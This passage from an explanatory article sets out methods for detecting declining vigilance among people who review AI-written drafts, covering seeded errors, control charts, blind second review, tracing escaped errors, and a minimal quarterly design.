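The calculation treats every seeded error as independent, so an organization that gave all 80 errors to one reviewer would learn little about the rest of the team. Seeding 80 errors into real work at a rate of 3% also requires nearly 2,700 drafts. A large hospital may reach that number in a few weeks, but a small law firm never will, so it has to test reviewers in a separate exercise.

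### Watching for a slow change

A control chart can show a change between these larger comparisons. Suppose a team seeds 20 errors a month and reviewers start by catching 80%. The chart marks a lower limit three standard errors below that rate:

0.80 − 3 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) = 0.53

A monthly catch rate below 53% calls for an investigation. But if the true catch rate drops to 60%, only about a quarter of months will fall below that limit. A running total detects this kind of change sooner. Each month, the team adds the percentage points by which the catch rate fell short of 70%, or subtracts the points by which it exceeded 70%, and never lets the total go below zero. If the true rate stays at 60%, the total rises by an average of 10 points a month, while at 80% it keeps returning to zero.

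The starting rate must stay fixed, because if the team recalculates it every year from recent results, the limit falls along with the catch rate. NASA's experience base widened in a similar way after each flight with damage.

Drafts should also be assigned to reviewers at random. If the most experienced reviewer takes all the difficult drafts, she will seem worse at catching errors than her colleagues. Random assignment can also test explanations for drift, such as habituation. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating people so that nobody reviews too much AI-written code. A team could randomly choose half of its reviewers, move them to human-written code for a month, and then give everyone comparable drafts with seeded errors. If habituation had lowered the catch rate, the reviewers who had a break should catch more of the errors.

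### Reviewing accepted work a second time

A blind second review finds errors in work that has already passed. The team draws a random sample of accepted work and removes the first reviewer's name, comments and decision. A second expert then reviews it without time pressure, and a third settles any disagreement about whether something is an error. If ten of 200 sampled reports contain a serious error, the best estimate for all accepted reports is 5%, and the true figure is probably between 3% and 9%.

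The second reviewer's standard may drift too, so the sample should include work accepted a year earlier, with the dates removed. If she has become more lenient, she will judge both years' work more leniently, and the comparison will still be fair.

Disagreement between reviewers doesn't by itself prove an error. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes blind reviews at a Houston laboratory, where a second firearms examiner judged the same evidence without seeing the first one's conclusions. The two examiners differed in eight of 40 cases and had to discuss their reasons. They eventually agreed every time, though one may simply have deferred to the other.

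A second review measures the quality of accepted work, so it can't show on its own whether reviewers have changed how carefully they check. If the drafts improve enough, accepted work will contain fewer errors even if people check less.

### Tracing errors back to the review

Some errors surface when a client complains or a program fails. For each one, the team should record its severity, who found it and when, and which review passed it. The error counts as escaped only if someone establishes that it was present and findable during that review.

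The team should count each error under the month when the work was reviewed, not the month when the error was found. Older reviews have had more time for their errors to surface, so to compare months fairly, the team should count only errors found within a fixed period after each review, such as 90 days.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends retrospectives of this kind for AI companies, but ranks them as the most laborious of the oversight measures it proposes. Retrospectives also miss errors that nobody notices, so if customers stop reading the reports, escaped errors will seem to disappear.

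### The dangers of planting errors

A seeded error can do harm if someone relies on it before it is corrected. A nurse could act on a wrong dose before the doctor opens the note. A law firm that filed a brief with a seeded citation would mislead a judge and break Rule 11 on purpose. The experiment with doctors' messages avoided such risks by using fictitious patients, and LePhantomCite avoided them by using excerpts from old briefs.

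The airport system is a good model because the fake threat exists only on the screen. When the screener spots one, the software removes it and the screener inspects the real image. A hospital can use invented patients in a training copy of its records, a law firm can use a closed case, and a software team can block the test change from merging. Someone outside the reviewing team should keep a list of every seeded error and confirm its removal. Urgent work should be exempt from seeding.

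The Houston laboratory tested people during live casework, using invented cases that resembled the police department's real ones. To keep the invented cases out of criminal investigations, it limited the fake fingerprint records to a local database and kept the DNA profiles out of the national one. It used police officers' names with their permission, and alerted those officers to the tests in case an analyst called with a question.

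Even a harmless test takes time away from real patients and clients. Staff should know that tests will happen, but not when. Managers should use the results to fix the process instead of punishing people.

Testing people with planted errors can also lead them to dismiss real ones. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no fake. Similarly, a doctor who finds a real error might think it is a test and not report it.

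### When reviewers spot the test

By the end of 2018, the Houston laboratory had completed 901 test cases, and its analysts had recognized 51 of them as tests. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer on some submission forms and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

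The laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who identified a test and charged $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts had to explain their reasoning, which helped the laboratory make later tests more realistic. But the reward also encouraged analysts to look for tests, which may lead them to examine cases differently than they would in their ordinary work.

Airports have the same difficulty. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visual flaws in some fakes could make the system less effective. In a document, a sentence in a different style or an odd file creation date could give away the fake.

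Excluding every test that a reviewer recognized would bias the results, because careful reviewers may recognize more of them. It is better to report the catch rate with and without those tests. If reviewers catch 56 of 80 seeded errors and recognize eight of those 56 as tests, the rate is 70% with the eight included and 67% without them.

A test can also be too easy. Houston classed all 901 completed cases as satisfactory, including one in which a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. The laboratory fixed its procedure afterwards, so the test was still useful. But when nobody fails, the results can't show improvement and may not show a small decline. The team has to decide beforehand what counts as a miss and include some errors that good reviewers often overlook.

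### A minimal design

A hospital department, law firm or software team with ten reviewers could do the following every quarter:

1. Give each reviewer 26 short drafts: eight with a seeded error, 13 that are sound and five borderline anchor items. This provides 80 faulty and 130 sound drafts across the team. At ten minutes each, it takes a reviewer a little over four hours.
2. Have an expert blindly review 50 pieces of work accepted that quarter and 50 from the first quarter, all without dates.
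3. Trace each escaped error to the review that passed it.
4. Keep a dated list of every decision to change the standard, with the reason for it.

A hospital would use notes and transcripts from invented visits, a law firm would use excerpts from briefs with the cited cases attached, and a software team would use small code changes. The seeded errors should be new each quarter but similar in difficulty. The team can check the difficulty by testing the errors on people outside the group.

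The table shows what to expect under each explanation if nothing else changes.

| Explanation | Seeded errors caught | Sound drafts flagged | Anchor items accepted | Errors in accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI drafts | No change | No change | No change | Fall |
| More tolerance | Fall | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Weaker detection | Fall | No change or rise | Little change | Rise |
| Skimming on ordinary days | No change | No change | No change | Rise |
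| Tired reviewers | Fall late in a shift | Varies | No change when rested | Rise late in a shift |
| New policy | Fall after the decision | Fall | Rise | Rise in the work it covers |

Skimming by reviewers would look the same as a decline in the quality of the AI's drafts, so the team should also check a few drafts before anyone reviews them. Because a sample of 50 accepted pieces is small, detecting anything but a large change in errors may take a year of results.

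A team that can't do all of this should keep the blind second review, because it covers real work done under ordinary pressure and doesn't require planted test items.
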